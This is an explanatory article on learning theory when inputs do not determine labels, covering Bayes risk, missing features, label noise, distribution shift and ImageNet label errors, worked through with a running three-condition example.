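# Learning without a deterministic target function: measurement noise, missing features and learnability

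## What does it mean for a learning problem to have no target function?

Supervised learning builds a prediction rule from examples that come with their answers. For example, a bank might use its files on past borrowers, which record who repaid, to predict whether a new applicant will repay. The simplest theory of supervised learning assumes that some function, called the target function, gives the correct answer for every case from its recorded facts. Learning then means finding that function or a close approximation to it.

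Many learning problems have no target function because the same input can lead to different outputs. For example, two loan applicants may submit identical files, yet one repays and the other defaults. Any rule that uses only the file will get one of them wrong. The difference may come from information missing from the file, an error in it, or chance. Learning theory handles all three cases by replacing the function with the probability of each output given the input. The learner then aims for the lowest error rate that the recorded information allows.

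Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's textbook *Understanding Machine Learning* (2014) introduces the basic vocabulary with the example of a newcomer to a Pacific island who wants to tell which papayas are tasty. The features, written x, are the recorded inputs, in this case a papaya's colour and softness. The label y is the output to be predicted, 1 for tasty and 0 for not. The training sample is the list of papayas that the newcomer has examined and tasted. The learner uses this sample to produce a predictor, a rule that assigns a label to every possible x. The loss measures how bad a single prediction is. It is usually 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise when labels are yes-or-no, and often the squared difference between prediction and label when they are numbers. The risk of a predictor is its expected loss on a new case, so for yes-or-no labels it is an error rate.

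A learner cannot compute the risk from the sample, because the risk depends on papayas that nobody has tasted. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David describe a predictor that memorises the sample and answers 0 for every other papaya. It makes no mistakes on the sample, but its risk is one half in their set-up, where half of all papayas are tasty. A learner therefore usually picks its rule from a hypothesis class, a set of candidate rules chosen before seeing the data, such as all rectangles in the plane of colour and softness.

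### A fixed function, or a distribution

Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, gave computational learning theory its first standard model, in which a fixed Boolean function F of many yes-or-no variables labels every input. The learner's task is to learn F. A routine called EXAMPLES supplies random inputs on which F is 1, drawn from a distribution unknown to the learner. A second routine, ORACLE, gives the value of F on any input the learner submits. Learning succeeds if, with probability at least 1 − 1/N, the resulting program never outputs 1 where F is 0 and misses at most a fraction 1/N of the positive cases. The user sets N, and the running time may grow only polynomially with it. Chance affects which examples the learner receives but not how inputs are labelled, since ORACLE always returns the same value for the same input.

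Even an incomplete input has exactly one label. Valiant lets variables be undetermined, and counts F as 1 on an incomplete input only if every way of filling in the missing values gives 1.

In the statistical setting, a case is a pair (x, y), and cases are drawn independently from a joint distribution. This distribution is the product of P(x), the frequency of each record x, and P(y|x), the frequency of each label y among cases with that record. In slides for a machine-learning course at the California Institute of Technology, Abu-Mostafa replaces y = f(x) with P(y|x) as the thing to be learned. He motivates the change with two credit-card applicants who are both 23, earn $30,000, have spent one year at their address and one in their job, and owe $15,000, but later behave differently. In the slides, P(x) only determines how much each record matters.

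A target function is then the special case in which P(y|x) is always 0 or 1. Whether a problem has one depends on the features as much as on the world. MLweb's *Deterministic VS stochastic framework*, a short teaching page, gives the example of telling apples from bananas, where a target function exists if the learner is given the fruit's length but not if it is given only the colour. In *Toward Efficient Agnostic Learning*, Kearns, Schapire and Sellie (1994) counted the strong assumptions about the target among the major limitations of Valiant's model, and their own general definition allows x and y to have no functional relationship.

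### Three conditions, two of them on record

For example, suppose a label is 1 when at least two of three yes-or-no conditions a, b and c hold. Conditions a and b each hold with probability 0.5, c holds with probability 0.3, and all three are independent. If we record all three, the learning problem has a target function, which is the majority of the three conditions.

If c is left out of the records, the label is still 1 when a and b both hold and 0 when neither holds, whatever the value of c. When exactly one of them holds, the label equals c, so identical records have label 1 in 30% of cases and label 0 in the other 70%.

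| a | b | Share of all cases | P(y = 1 given a and b) | Best prediction | Errors, as a share of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 25% | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 0 | 1 | 25% | 0.3 | 0 | 7.5% |
| 1 | 0 | 25% | 0.3 | 0 | 7.5% |
| 1 | 1 | 25% | 1 | 1 | 0% |

The Bayes predictor is the rule with the lowest possible risk for the given features and loss. That risk is called the Bayes risk, or irreducible error. For yes-or-no labels, the Bayes predictor predicts 1 wherever P(y = 1|x) is at least one half, and 0 elsewhere. In this example, it predicts 1 only when a and b both hold. It errs only on the mixed records, which make up half of all cases, and it gets 30% of those wrong, so the Bayes risk is 0.5 × 0.3 = 15%.

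To see why no rule on a and b does better, write p(x) for P(y = 1|x) and look at one record at a time. Answering 1 errs with probability 1 − p(x), answering 0 errs with probability p(x), and the smaller of the two is the best that any answer can achieve at that record. The answer at one record puts no constraint on the answer at another, so the lowest total is the average of these minima:

Bayes risk = E[min(p(x), 1 − p(x))] = ¼ (0 + 0.3 + 0.3 + 0) = 0.15.

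Of the sixteen deterministic rules on two yes-or-no features, the best errs in 15% of cases and the next best in 25%. A randomised rule that imitates the frequencies does worse than the best rule. If it answers 1 at random in 30% of the mixed cases, it errs in 42% of them (2 × 0.3 × 0.7), or 21% of all cases. More data would not help either, since a learner with an unlimited sample would have the figure 0.3 exactly and would still be wrong 15% of the time. The formula also shows that the Bayes risk is zero only if p(x) is 0 or 1 on every record that occurs, that is, only if there is a target function.

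A learning problem with no target function can still have a function to learn. Abu-Mostafa's slides split a noisy label into its average given x and a remainder, the noise. The average is a function of x, but it does not give the label itself. On a mixed record whose label is 1 in 30% of cases and 0 in the rest, the average is 0.3, and the noise is +0.7 in 30% of cases and −0.3 in the rest, which averages to zero.

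Valiant's convention for partial inputs treats the missing feature differently. When c is undetermined, the input a = 1, b = 0 always gets the label 0, because one possible value of c gives 0. An input is labelled 1 only if its known features guarantee that label, whereas in the statistical setting the label is the outcome that occurred. In this example, Valiant's concept and the Bayes predictor are both "a and b", but only because c holds less than half the time. If c held with probability 0.8, the Bayes predictor would be "a or b", while Valiant's concept would still be "a and b".

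### Four sources of mixed labels

Kearns and Schapire (1994) formalized such problems in *Efficient Distribution-Free Learning of Probabilistic Concepts*. A probabilistic concept, or p-concept, is a function that assigns to each input x the probability p(x) that its label is 1. In the three-condition example, the p-concept takes the values 0, 0.3, 0.3 and 1. Valiant's concepts are the p-concepts whose values are all 0 or 1. The learner sees only inputs labeled 0 or 1, not their probabilities. When inputs are described in detail, the same one rarely appears twice, so the learner usually can't estimate p(x) by counting the labels for each x.

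Kearns and Schapire motivate the definition with four cases in which the uncertainty has different causes. In the first, a meteorologist measures temperature, pressure and wind and announces a 70% chance of rain. Kearns and Schapire point out that the weather could in principle be deterministic, with measurements too few and too coarse to determine the outcome. The uncertainty then comes from missing information, as it does in the three-condition example, where recording c removes the uncertainty entirely.

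College admission is less clear-cut. Some applicants would be accepted or rejected whoever read their file, but for borderline applicants the decision depends a good deal on which admissions officer reads it. Kearns and Schapire attribute this to the diversity of human behaviour, though the officer's identity could instead be considered another missing feature. Recording it would surely help predict the decision, but might not make it fully predictable, because the same officer may judge the same file differently on different days.

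On the usual view, whether a particle's spin will point up or down in a magnetic field is at least partly random in itself. If that view is right, no additional input feature would let a physicist predict the outcome with certainty.

In the last case, a child learns to recognize chairs. People agree about most objects but disagree about stools and benches, and the child hears only "chair" or "not a chair". The concept has no sharp boundary, even though nothing about the object is hidden and no physical process is random. Here p(x) can stand for the degree to which the object counts as a chair. Kearns and Schapire treat "tall" the same way. The share of people who would call someone tall never falls as height rises.

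A learning algorithm receives the same kind of data in all four cases. In *Statistical Learning Theory*, von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008) discuss two reasons why an input may not determine its label. One is label noise, as when a person sorting email accidentally marks a harmless message as spam. The other is overlap between classes, as when the task is to predict a person's sex from height alone. If 60% of people who are 1.70 metres tall are men, any rule based only on height errs on at least 40% of people of that height. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf argue that the source does not matter for learning, because P(y|x) covers both. That is correct as long as the aim is to predict labels as they appear in the data. The source does matter when the aim is to reduce the error, because different sources need different remedies. A better thermometer can reduce measurement noise, for example, but it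 cannot clarify the definition of a chair.

Kearns and Schapire also stress that the uncertainty in their cases has structure. Days with nearly identical conditions have nearly equal chances of rain, and a cloudless sky puts the chance close to 0. They contrast this with the noise models of the time, which typically gave every input the same chance of a corrupted label or let an adversary choose the corruption. In those models, the learner tried to filter out the noise and recover a deterministic concept. The three-condition example shows that the two kinds of uncertainty can produce the same error rate. Suppose the true rule were "a and b", and a clerk flipped 15% of all labels at random. The Bayes predictor and the Bayes risk would be the same as before, but the probability of label 1 would be 0.15 on three of the records and 0.85 on the fourth, instead of the 0, 0.3, 0.3 and 1 that result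 from leaving c unrecorded.

### A target outside the hypothesis class, and chance in the algorithm

A learner can fail to reach zero risk even when a target function exists, because no rule in its hypothesis class matches that function. Abu-Mostafa calls this mismatch "deterministic noise" and defines it as f(x) − h\*(x), where f is the target function and h\* is the best approximation to it within the class. Unlike stochastic noise, it depends on the hypothesis class and is fixed for a given x.

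The three-condition example becomes a case of this if c is recorded but the class contains only rules of the form "predict 1 when all the conditions on this list hold". The best rule is still "a and b", and it still errs in 15% of cases. But now cases with the same record always have the same label, and the errors all fall on two records (c together with just one of a and b), where the rule is always wrong. Adding the majority rule to the class would allow zero error, whereas no enlargement of the class reduces the error when c is unrecorded.

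The part of a target function that the class cannot express is called deterministic noise because a flexible curve fitted to few data points bends to fit it, just as it would bend to fit random noise. In the lecture *Overfitting*, Abu-Mostafa (2012) fitted polynomials of order 2 and order 10 to noiseless data points from a 50th-order polynomial. The 10th-order fit had the lower error on those points, 0.00001 against 0.029, but its error on fresh points was 7,680, against 0.120 for the 2nd-order fit. When the target was a 10th-order polynomial with random noise, the gap on fresh points was smaller, 9.00 against 0.127. The figure of 7,680 reflects the difficulty of finding a good 10th-order fit from a small sample and does not measure the deterministic noise itself. Every 2nd-order polynomial is also a 10th-order one with some coefficients at zero, so the best 10th-order approximation to the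 target is at least as good as the best 2nd-order one.

The word "agnostic" can blur the same distinction. In agnostic learning, a learner is judged against the best rule in a class, and today the term usually allows any joint distribution of features and labels. But the "agnostic PAC model" of Kearns and colleagues assumes that some Boolean function generated the labels (PAC, for "probably approximately correct", is the usual name for models that follow Valiant's). That function may be arbitrarily complicated and far outside the class, but identical inputs always get the same label.

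Randomness inside the learning algorithm is a separate matter. Many training procedures start from random initial values or go through the sample in random order, so two runs on the same data can produce different predictors. This can happen even when every input has exactly one label. Fixing the random seed removes this variation because every run then makes the same "random" choices. On the three-condition data without c, however, a procedure with a fixed seed still errs in at least 15% of fresh cases on average.

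## How do missing features make a deterministic rule look random?

Cases with identical records can still differ in something nobody wrote down. If the label depends on it, a fixed rule appears to give random answers. Suppose y = f(x, z), where f is an ordinary function, x stands for the recorded features, and z is a hidden variable, a quantity that affects the label but is absent from the records. Someone who knew both x and z would know y for certain. A learner who sees only x faces a mixture of cases with different values of z, and the share of them with label 1 is the average of f over that mixture:

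P(y = 1|x) = Σ P(z|x) f(x, z), summed over all values of z.

In the three-condition example with c left off the records, f equals c when a is the only recorded condition that holds, so the average of f over those cases is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3.

The weights P(z|x) are the frequencies of the hidden values among cases with record x. In the example they are the same for every record, because c is independent of a and b. If c instead held in 80% of the cases with only a and in 10% of the cases with only b, f would still be symmetric in a and b, but the Bayes predictor would be "a". A recorded feature can therefore help prediction through its association with a hidden feature, as well as through its own effect on the label.

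### What each recorded feature removes

The Bayes risk of the three-condition problem depends on which conditions the records include. The last column of the table gives the Bayes risk under squared loss, here called the irreducible variance.

| Recorded features | Lowest possible error rate | Irreducible variance |
|---|---|---|
| none | 40% | 0.24 |
| a | 25% | 0.1775 |
| c | 25% | 0.1875 |
| a and c | 25% | 0.125 |
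| a and b | 15% | 0.105 |
| a, b and c | 0% | 0 |

With no features, the best rule always answers 0 and errs in the 40% of cases with label 1. With only feature a, the best rule answers 1 when a holds and 0 otherwise. It errs in 35% of the cases with a and 15% of those without it, or 25% overall.

Adding a feature never raises the Bayes risk, whatever the loss function. Any rule on x is also a rule on x and z that ignores z, so the best rule on x and z is at least as good as the best rule on x. *Minimum Excess Risk in Bayesian Learning* (2020) contains the more general result that if U is related to y only through V, then no loss function gives U a lower Bayes risk than V. Blurring, compressing or rounding the features therefore cannot lower the Bayes risk.

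Adding a feature computed from the existing ones cannot remove this apparent randomness, as *Theoretical Foundations of Forward Feature Selection Methods based on Mutual Information* (2017) proves for error rates. Ashiya and Malik (2026), in *Is the learner or the summary the limit?*, give a practical case from physics. An air-shower array is a field of detectors that records the particles a cosmic ray sets off in the atmosphere. Physicists usually reduce its signals to a few fitted numbers and predict the energy of the original particle from those. Ashiya and Malik drew images from the fitted numbers of simulated showers, so the images contained no information beyond those numbers, and trained a neural network on them. The network's typical error was 0.1227, in units of the base-10 logarithm of the energy, against 0.1230 for a simpler method that used the numbers directly.

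Measuring another feature can also leave the error rate unchanged. In the table, adding c to a does not lower the error rate, although c affects the label. Among cases with a, 65% have label 1. Recording c splits them into a group where all have label 1 and a group where half do, and 1 is still a best answer in both. Among cases without a, 0 likewise remains a best answer in both groups. The error rate falls only when the new feature splits cases that used to share a record into groups with no best answer in common.

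Squared loss registers smaller improvements. Code the label as 0 or 1 and let the predictor output any number. The best output is then p(x) = P(y = 1|x), and the remaining loss at x is the variance of the label there, p(x)(1 − p(x)). The law of total variance splits this into a part that remains once z is known and a part that z explains:

Var(y|x) = E[Var(y|x, z) | x] + Var(p(x, z) | x).

Here p(x, z) is the probability of label 1 given both x and z. Averaging over x gives the amount that z removes:

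E[Var(y|x)] − E[Var(y|x, z)] = E[(p(x, z) − p(x))²].

Ashiya and Malik state that, for any numerical label, a new feature lowers the Bayes risk by the mean squared change it causes in the best prediction. Recording feature a moves the prediction from 0.4 to either 0.65 or 0.15, a change of 0.25 in both cases, which removes 0.25² = 0.0625 of the original Bayes risk of 0.24. Recording b next moves the prediction by 0.35 in half the cases and by 0.15 in the other half, which removes another 0.0725. Recording c last removes the remaining 0.105.

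Adding c first removes only 0.0525, half as much as adding it last. How much of the randomness is due to c therefore depends on what else the records contain.

The same accounting applies to cosmic rays. The fitted numbers include estimates of how many particles reached the ground. Ashiya and Malik replaced these estimates with the true counts, which are known in the simulations. This removed 70–72% of the error variance for showers below 10¹⁵ electronvolts, but only 24–26% between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁷. When labels are numerical, a feature can also be informative without reducing squared loss. A feature that shows how far the label will be from its average, but not in which direction, leaves the best prediction unchanged.

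### Features that work only in combination

Suppose two fair coins are tossed and the label is 1 when they land differently. The two coins together determine the label, but given only one of them, the label is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the best rule errs half the time, as it would with no features. Slides for the course Introduction to Machine Learning show the same pattern with a chessboard, where a square's colour depends on its row and column jointly and neither alone helps predict it. With more coins, the label can be their parity, which is 1 when an odd number land heads. Hiding any one coin then makes the label a fair coin toss, even if all the others are seen.

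Anyone who screens features one at a time would discard both coins. The same problem can arise when features interact less strongly. *Pre-Selection of Independent Binary Features* (2012) shows that even when yes-or-no features are independent within each class, one cannot judge a feature's contribution in isolation, and concludes that a ranking must account for the features already chosen.

Features that look redundant can also improve prediction when used together. *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection* (Guyon and Elisseeff, 2003) gives an example with two classes of points centred at (−1, −1) and (1, 1), with independent normal scatter of standard deviation 1 in each coordinate. Each coordinate alone separates the classes equally well, but averaging the two reduces the scatter by a factor of √2. If the classes are equally common, this lowers the best possible error rate from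 about 16% to about 8%. The second coordinate works like a repeated measurement, and would add nothing if each point's random displacement were the same in both coordinates.

### Why an extra feature can still hurt a learner

The Bayes risk is the risk of the best possible rule, but a learner has to estimate a rule from a finite sample. Adding ten irrelevant yes-or-no features would split each record of the three-condition example into 1,024 different records, and a learner that counted labels separately for each would have few or no examples for most of them. In practice, the error often falls as features are added and then rises again, which *Pre-Selection of Independent Binary Features* calls the "peaking phenomenon" or "Hughes paradox".

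Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, worked out the effect for two equally common classes with normally distributed features. The class centres are μ and −μ, and every feature has variance σ² around its centre. The ratio S = ‖μ‖²/σ² measures how well separated the classes are. The learner averages N examples from each class to estimate the centres and assigns a new case to the nearer estimate. With d features, its error rate is approximately

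Q(√S / √(1 + (d/(2S) + 1)/N + d/(4S N²))),

where Q(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t. As N grows, this approaches the Bayes risk, Q(√S), which does not depend on d.

When S = 4, the Bayes risk is 2.3%. With ten examples per class and 2,000 features, the formula gives an error rate of 35%. First reducing the data to 100 dimensions that preserve the full separation lowers this to 10%. With 1,000 examples per class, the error rate is 3.7% without the reduction and 2.3% with it. Turgeman and Tirer proved that such a reduction always lowers the approximate error for any finite sample size. The reduction has to keep the direction that separates the classes, and a careless one can discard the feature that matters. Turgeman and Tirer also showed that a learner can find this direction from enough unlabelled cases.

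### Every conditional distribution has a hidden-variable form

Hiding a variable turns a function into a conditional distribution. Conversely, a conditional distribution can be written as a function with a hidden variable. *Structure and Complexity of Perfect Functional Representations* (Coban, Shkel and Telatar, 2026) states this result as the functional representation lemma, which machine-learning researchers also call noise outsourcing. For any pair of random variables x and y of the usual kinds, there is a random variable u, independent of x, and a deterministic function g such that y = g(x, u).

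To prove this for yes-or-no labels, let u be uniform between 0 and 1, and let g(x, u) be 1 when u is below p(x) and 0 otherwise. Label 1 then occurs with probability p(x) at every x. To construct u for existing labels, draw it uniformly between 0 and p(x) if y = 1, and between p(x) and 1 if y = 0. Then u is uniform at every x, hence independent of x, and y is 1 exactly when u is below p(x). For a numerical label, *Network Compression* (2013) uses the inverse of the conditional distribution function, so g(x, u) is the value that y stays below with probability u at that x.

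A single random number is enough even if y is a long list of numbers, but g can then be highly discontinuous, according to *Generalized Engression Models* (2026). The lemma guarantees that a function exists, but not that anyone could learn it or that u corresponds to anything measurable.

Many different hidden variables can also produce the same P(y|x). Coban and colleagues describe a standard form in which the hidden variable is a list with one label for every possible x, and the actual x selects the entry. Each entry must have the right probability of being 1, but the entries may be related in any way. In the three-condition example, the entries for "only a" and "only b" must each be 1 with probability 0.3. If c is the hidden variable, the two entries are always equal. They would agree 58% of the time if they were independent, and 40% of the time if they were never both 1. These versions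 differ on what would have happened to a case if it had had b instead of a, but they all produce the same P(y|x) because we observe only one entry from each case's list.

A researcher therefore cannot distinguish a hidden variable from intrinsic chance using only independent cases of x and y, however many there are. The data would be the same if c existed but went unrecorded, or if each mixed case were decided by an intrinsically random toss of a 30% coin. Whether intrinsic chance exists is a question for physics and philosophy. To find evidence of a hidden variable, a researcher needs something more, such as a new measurement that predicts the remaining variation, or groups of cases that share the same hidden value.

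### When the hidden variable shifts

As long as c holds in 30% of cases, independently from one case to the next, it acts as noise that sets a minimum error but doesn't change which rule is best. Now suppose c holds in 60% of cases. The function f and the frequencies of a and b stay the same, but the probability of label 1 on mixed records rises from 0.3 to 0.6. The old rule, "a and b", now errs in 60% of mixed cases, or 30% of all cases, whereas "a or b" would err in only 20% of all cases. A larger sample from the old population would not have prevented this, and monitoring a and b would not reveal it, because their distribution has not changed. If the records included c, the majority rule would still make no errors.

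*Robustness to Spurious Correlations via Human Annotations* (2020) gives a medical example. A model learns to predict heart disease from features such as obesity in the general population, and is then applied to recent smokers in a rehabilitation centre, where the relation between obesity and heart disease is different. If smoking is the only unrecorded variable that differs between the two groups, the relation is the same in both groups once smoking is recorded.

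Changes in P(y|x) appear to be common in tabular data about people. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) examined 169 pairs of places or periods in which a model trained on one lost more than 8 percentage points of accuracy on the other. They attributed over half of the drop to a change in P(y|x) in 87.2% of these pairs, and they conjecture that missing features are the reason. Missing features are less of a problem for images, since people usually label an image from what is visible in it.

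Liu and colleagues describe a model trained on Californian census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. It was right for 81.7% of people in California but only 71.4% in Puerto Rico. When they added a variable for how well a person speaks English, the figures rose to 81.8% and 79.7%. The variable barely improved accuracy in California, so a test on Californian data alone would have given little reason to include it. They offer the case as an illustration rather than a rigorous analysis, but it shows that a feature's effect on the Bayes risk in one population can badly understate its value in another.

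A change in P(y|x) is not enough to identify its cause. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) lists a changed mechanism, a shifted hidden variable and biased selection of cases as causes that look the same statistically but need different remedies. In the three-condition example, a rise from 0.3 to 0.6 on the mixed records could also mean that f itself had changed.

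When nobody can record the hidden variable, a proxy for it may help, but whether using the proxy is safer depends on what is likely to shift. *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (2026) uses a model in which y = h + r + noise, where h is hidden and r is recorded. The proxy is a second recorded feature, q = h − r + noise, and h, r and the two noise terms are independent standard normal variables. Predicting from r alone gives a mean squared error of 2, and predicting from r and q gives 1.5. If the average of h then rises by 2 and neither rule is refitted, the errors become 6 and 2.5, because q partly tracks the change. If instead h stays as it was and the variance of the noise in q grows from 1 to more than 3, the rule that uses q does worse than the one that ignores it.

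### When many cases share the hidden variable

Suppose now that c describes the season, so it is the same for every case within a season, and that it holds in 30% of seasons. In a season without c, the label is 1 exactly when a and b both hold. A learner with data from that season alone finds a perfect deterministic rule, "a and b". The rule would also make no errors on a randomly held-out part of that data. If c holds in the next season, the labels follow "a or b", and the learned rule is wrong whenever exactly one of a and b holds, which is half of all cases.

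A learner that always uses the previous season's rule fails in this way whenever c changes. If seasons are independent, its average error is 21%, the same as for the randomised rule that imitates the frequencies. Always using "a and b" would give 15%. The mistake is to treat the cases as independent. A thousand cases from one season contain a thousand draws of a and b but only one of c, so estimating how often c holds takes many seasons.

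The test data must then also come from other seasons. Ashiya and Malik faced this problem because their simulated data contain up to three copies of each shower, with the same energy and direction but placed at different points on the detector field. They kept all copies of a shower together, in either the training data or the test data.

*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) shows that pooling data from different groups can also mislead. In its simulation, y rises with x within every group, but the average of a hidden variable differs between groups. A straight line fitted to the pooled data slopes downwards, an instance of Simpson's paradox. Giving the model summary statistics of x for each group recovers the upward slope, because the summaries carry some information about the hidden variable.

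Shared hidden variables leave evidence in grouped data. Ten mixed records from the same season always have the same label if they share c, but would do so only about 3% of the time if chance decided each label separately. A learner that knows the season and f can infer c from the first mixed record with a known label, and then correctly predict every case in that season.

### Learning a rule with hidden parts

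If the hidden variable varies independently from case to case, a learner can sometimes recover everything about the rule that the records allow. Kearns and Schapire studied rules that require a list of visible conditions and also some hidden condition. Their example is recognising Coke. A drink that is brown, fizzy and sweet may be Coke or Pepsi, but a drink that lacks any of these properties is certainly not Coke. Let M(x) be 1 when all the visible conditions hold and 0 otherwise, and let α be the probability that the hidden condition holds. If the hidden condition is independent of the visible features, the probability of label 1 is

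p(x) = α · M(x).

A label of 0 is ambiguous because either part of the rule may have failed, whereas a label of 1 means that all the visible conditions held. The algorithm therefore works as follows.

1. It estimates how often label 1 occurs. If this is very rare, it outputs probability 0 for every case and stops.
2. It passes only the cases with label 1 to Valiant's algorithm for learning conjunctions, which starts from a list of all possible conditions and strikes out each one that some case violates. What remains is an estimate of M that is never 1 where M is 0.
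3. Among all cases that satisfy the estimated M, it computes the share with label 1, which estimates α.

In the second step, independence ensures that the cases with label 1 are a representative sample of those that satisfy M, whatever the value of α. Kearns and Schapire proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the output differs from p(x) by at most ε on average. The running time is polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the number of visible features, and the visible features may have any distribution.

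Without independence, no such guarantee is possible for hidden-variable problems in general. Kearns and colleagues note that even a trivial rule can then produce any p(x). For example, if the label equals a hidden bit, p(x) is the probability that the bit is 1 given x, which could be any function of x.

Assuming independence, Kearns and colleagues extended the result to rules satisfied when at least one of k conjunctions holds, for a fixed k. The majority rule, "a and b" or "a and c" or "b and c", has this form. Hiding c turns it into an ordered list of tests with rising probabilities of label 1. If neither a nor b holds, the probability is 0; otherwise, if a fails, it is 0.3; otherwise, if b fails, it is 0.3; otherwise, it is 1. An earlier algorithm by Kearns and Schapire learns such lists by finding the test whose cases have label 1 least often, putting it first, setting those cases aside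 and repeating the search on the rest.

The best rule on the visible features may differ from the original rule with the hidden features deleted. Kearns and colleagues consider the rule "w₁ and x₁, or w₂ and x₂", where w₁ and w₂ are hidden and each holds independently with probability 0.4. Deleting them leaves "x₁ or x₂". But the label is 1 in only 40% of cases when exactly one of the visible conditions holds, and in 64% (1 − 0.6²) when both hold. The Bayes predictor picks the more likely label, so it is "x₁ and x₂".

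For some other short rules, hiding variables can make the length of the formula for the exact Bayes predictor grow exponentially with the number of visible features. Kearns and colleagues constructed examples from rules that are true only when every condition in a list holds. Each condition joins two variables with "or", such as "s₁ or r₁", where each sᵢ is visible and each rᵢ is hidden. In most of these examples, however, p(x) is so close to one half everywhere that a very simple rule has nearly the same error rate as the Bayes predictor. Kearns and colleagues left open whether an efficient algorithm exists for this class.

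## How does measurement error make identical inputs map to different outputs?

Errors in recording a feature or label can leave a learning problem without a target function even when no relevant feature is missing. In the three-condition example with a, b and c all recorded, the true label is always their majority. If a clerk miscopies a random 10% of the labels, every combination of a, b and c occurs with both labels, and no rule can match more than 90% of the recorded labels.

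Suppose instead that the labels are right but the clerk misreads b in 10% of cases. When a and c agree, they determine the label, so misreading b has no effect on it. When they differ, which happens in half of all cases, the label equals the true value of b, so cases with the same recorded values can have different labels. The best rule then errs in 5% of cases.

A wrong label in the data does not make the case itself harder to predict, and a learner that is not misled by the noise can still predict the correct label. A misread feature does make the case harder to predict, because it removes information that the predictor needs at prediction time.

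### Label errors that strike at random

Suppose that each label is flipped with probability q, below one half, whatever the case. Consider a rule that errs at rate e against the correct labels. It disagrees with the recorded label if it is right and the label was flipped, which has probability (1 − e)q, or if it is wrong and the label was not flipped, which has probability e(1 − q). Adding the two gives

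error against recorded labels = q + (1 − 2q) × error against correct labels.

Jabbari, Holte and Zilles, in *PAC-Learning with General Class Noise Models*, credit this formula to Angluin and Laird, who introduced the model of random label flips in 1988.

With c unrecorded, the best rule in the three-condition example is "a and b", which errs in 15% of cases. If a clerk flips 10% of the labels, the rule's error against the recorded labels is 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 22%. The probability of a recorded 1 becomes 0.1 when neither a nor b holds, 0.34 when exactly one does, and 0.9 when both do. These probabilities are closer to one half than the original 0, 0.3 and 1, but each stays on the same side of it, so the best rule is still "a and b".

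By the formula, the same is true in any hypothesis class. When q < ½, 1 − 2q is positive, so a rule with fewer errors against the correct labels also has fewer against the recorded ones. The noise shrinks the gap between two rules' error rates to 1 − 2q times its original size, so a learner needs more examples to tell which rule is better. At q = ½ the gap is zero, and the recorded labels carry no information about the correct ones.

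Noise in the test labels also distorts the score. A perfect rule would appear to err in 10% of cases, and "a and b" appears to err in 22%. Anyone who knows q can recover the true error rate of "a and b", which is (0.22 − 0.1)/0.8 = 0.15. With numerical labels, an independent error that averages zero adds its variance to the squared loss of every rule but does not change the best prediction.

### Label errors that depend on the case

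Real labelling errors often favour one class. Let r₀ be the share of true 0s that the clerk records as 1, and r₁ the share of true 1s that the clerk records as 0. If the true probability of label 1 is p(x), the probability of a recorded 1 is

r₀ + (1 − r₀ − r₁) p(x).

Suppose the clerk copies every 1 correctly but records 40% of the 0s as 1, and c is again unrecorded. When exactly one of a and b holds, the share of recorded 1s rises from 0.3 to 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.58, so the best rule for predicting the recorded labels is now "a or b". This rule disagrees with the correct labels in 70% of the cases where exactly one of a and b holds, or 35% of all cases, compared with 15% of all cases for "a and b". A larger sample would make the learner more likely to choose the wrong rule. If the clerk's error rates are known, the learner can correct for them by predicting 1 only where the share of recorded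 1s exceeds a threshold of 0.4 + 0.6 × ½ = 0.7.

If c were recorded, the same clerk's errors would leave the majority rule the best one, because the share of recorded 1s would be 0.4 where the true label is 0 and 1 where it is 1. As long as both error rates are below one half, class-dependent noise can change the Bayes predictor only where the correct label was already uncertain. In this example, the learner is misled only when the feature is missing and the clerk is biased.

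Errors that depend on the input can mislead a learner even when a target function exists. Suppose the correct label is 1 when at least two of three recorded conditions, a, b and c, hold, but a clerk ignores c and writes 1 only when a and b both hold. The clerk's labels are wrong in the 15% of cases where c holds with just one of a and b. A learner will find that "a and b" fits the recorded labels perfectly, while the correct rule appears to err in those cases.

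A learner cannot detect the problem from such data, because an accurate clerk would produce exactly the same records if the true rule were "a and b". Jabbari and colleagues state the general principle that if the noise makes two target functions produce the same data, no number of examples can distinguish them, and a learner cannot guarantee an error below half the rate at which they disagree. In this example, this limit is 7.5%.

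One plausible kind of input-dependent noise affects cases near the boundary between labels. In character recognition, for instance, annotators mislabel a character more often the more it resembles another. Jabbari and colleagues model this by setting the probability that a case is labeled 1 to the share of true 1s among all cases within some distance of it. A 1 surrounded by 0s is then usually labeled 0. If the target function is a threshold on a single number, a learner can still recover it, because the share of cases labeled 1 never falls as the number rises. But they also show that some classes of functions learnable without noise become unlearnable under this model.

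### Label errors in two standard test sets

ImageNet is a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, and accuracy on its validation set of 50,000 images is the most widely reported score in image recognition. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled all 50,000 images with seven trained annotators, who drew a box around each object that stands out at first sight. They found that about 12% of the original labels are wrong. They also found that 33.3% of the images show objects from more than one class, so a single label is partly arbitrary, and that 3.8% show nothing from any of the 1,000 classes.

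The error rate is uncertain. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) calculated a rate of 11.1% from the new labels, excluding images with an unsure annotation, and 15.7% from an earlier relabelling. The two relabellings agree for only 86% of images on whether the original label is right. Other test sets have far fewer label errors. In CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, Guo found that 0.8% of labels differ from the most common of about 50 human votes per image.

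Correcting ImageNet's labels helped some models far more than others, whereas random errors would lower every good model's score by about the same amount. On the images that show at least one valid class, the accuracy of GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, rose from 72.5% to 77.6%, while the accuracy of EVA-02, an image classifier trained on ImageNet labels, rose only from 91.33% to 91.38%. Part of any gain comes from more lenient scoring, since the new labels accept any class present in the image. But the figures of Volkov and colleagues also imply that EVA-02 gave the same wrong answer as the original label on at least 1,370 of the 4,150 images where that label was wrong and a valid class was present. With 999 wrong classes to choose from, two unrelated errors would almost never match, so many of ImageNet's label errors must follow patterns that a model can learn.

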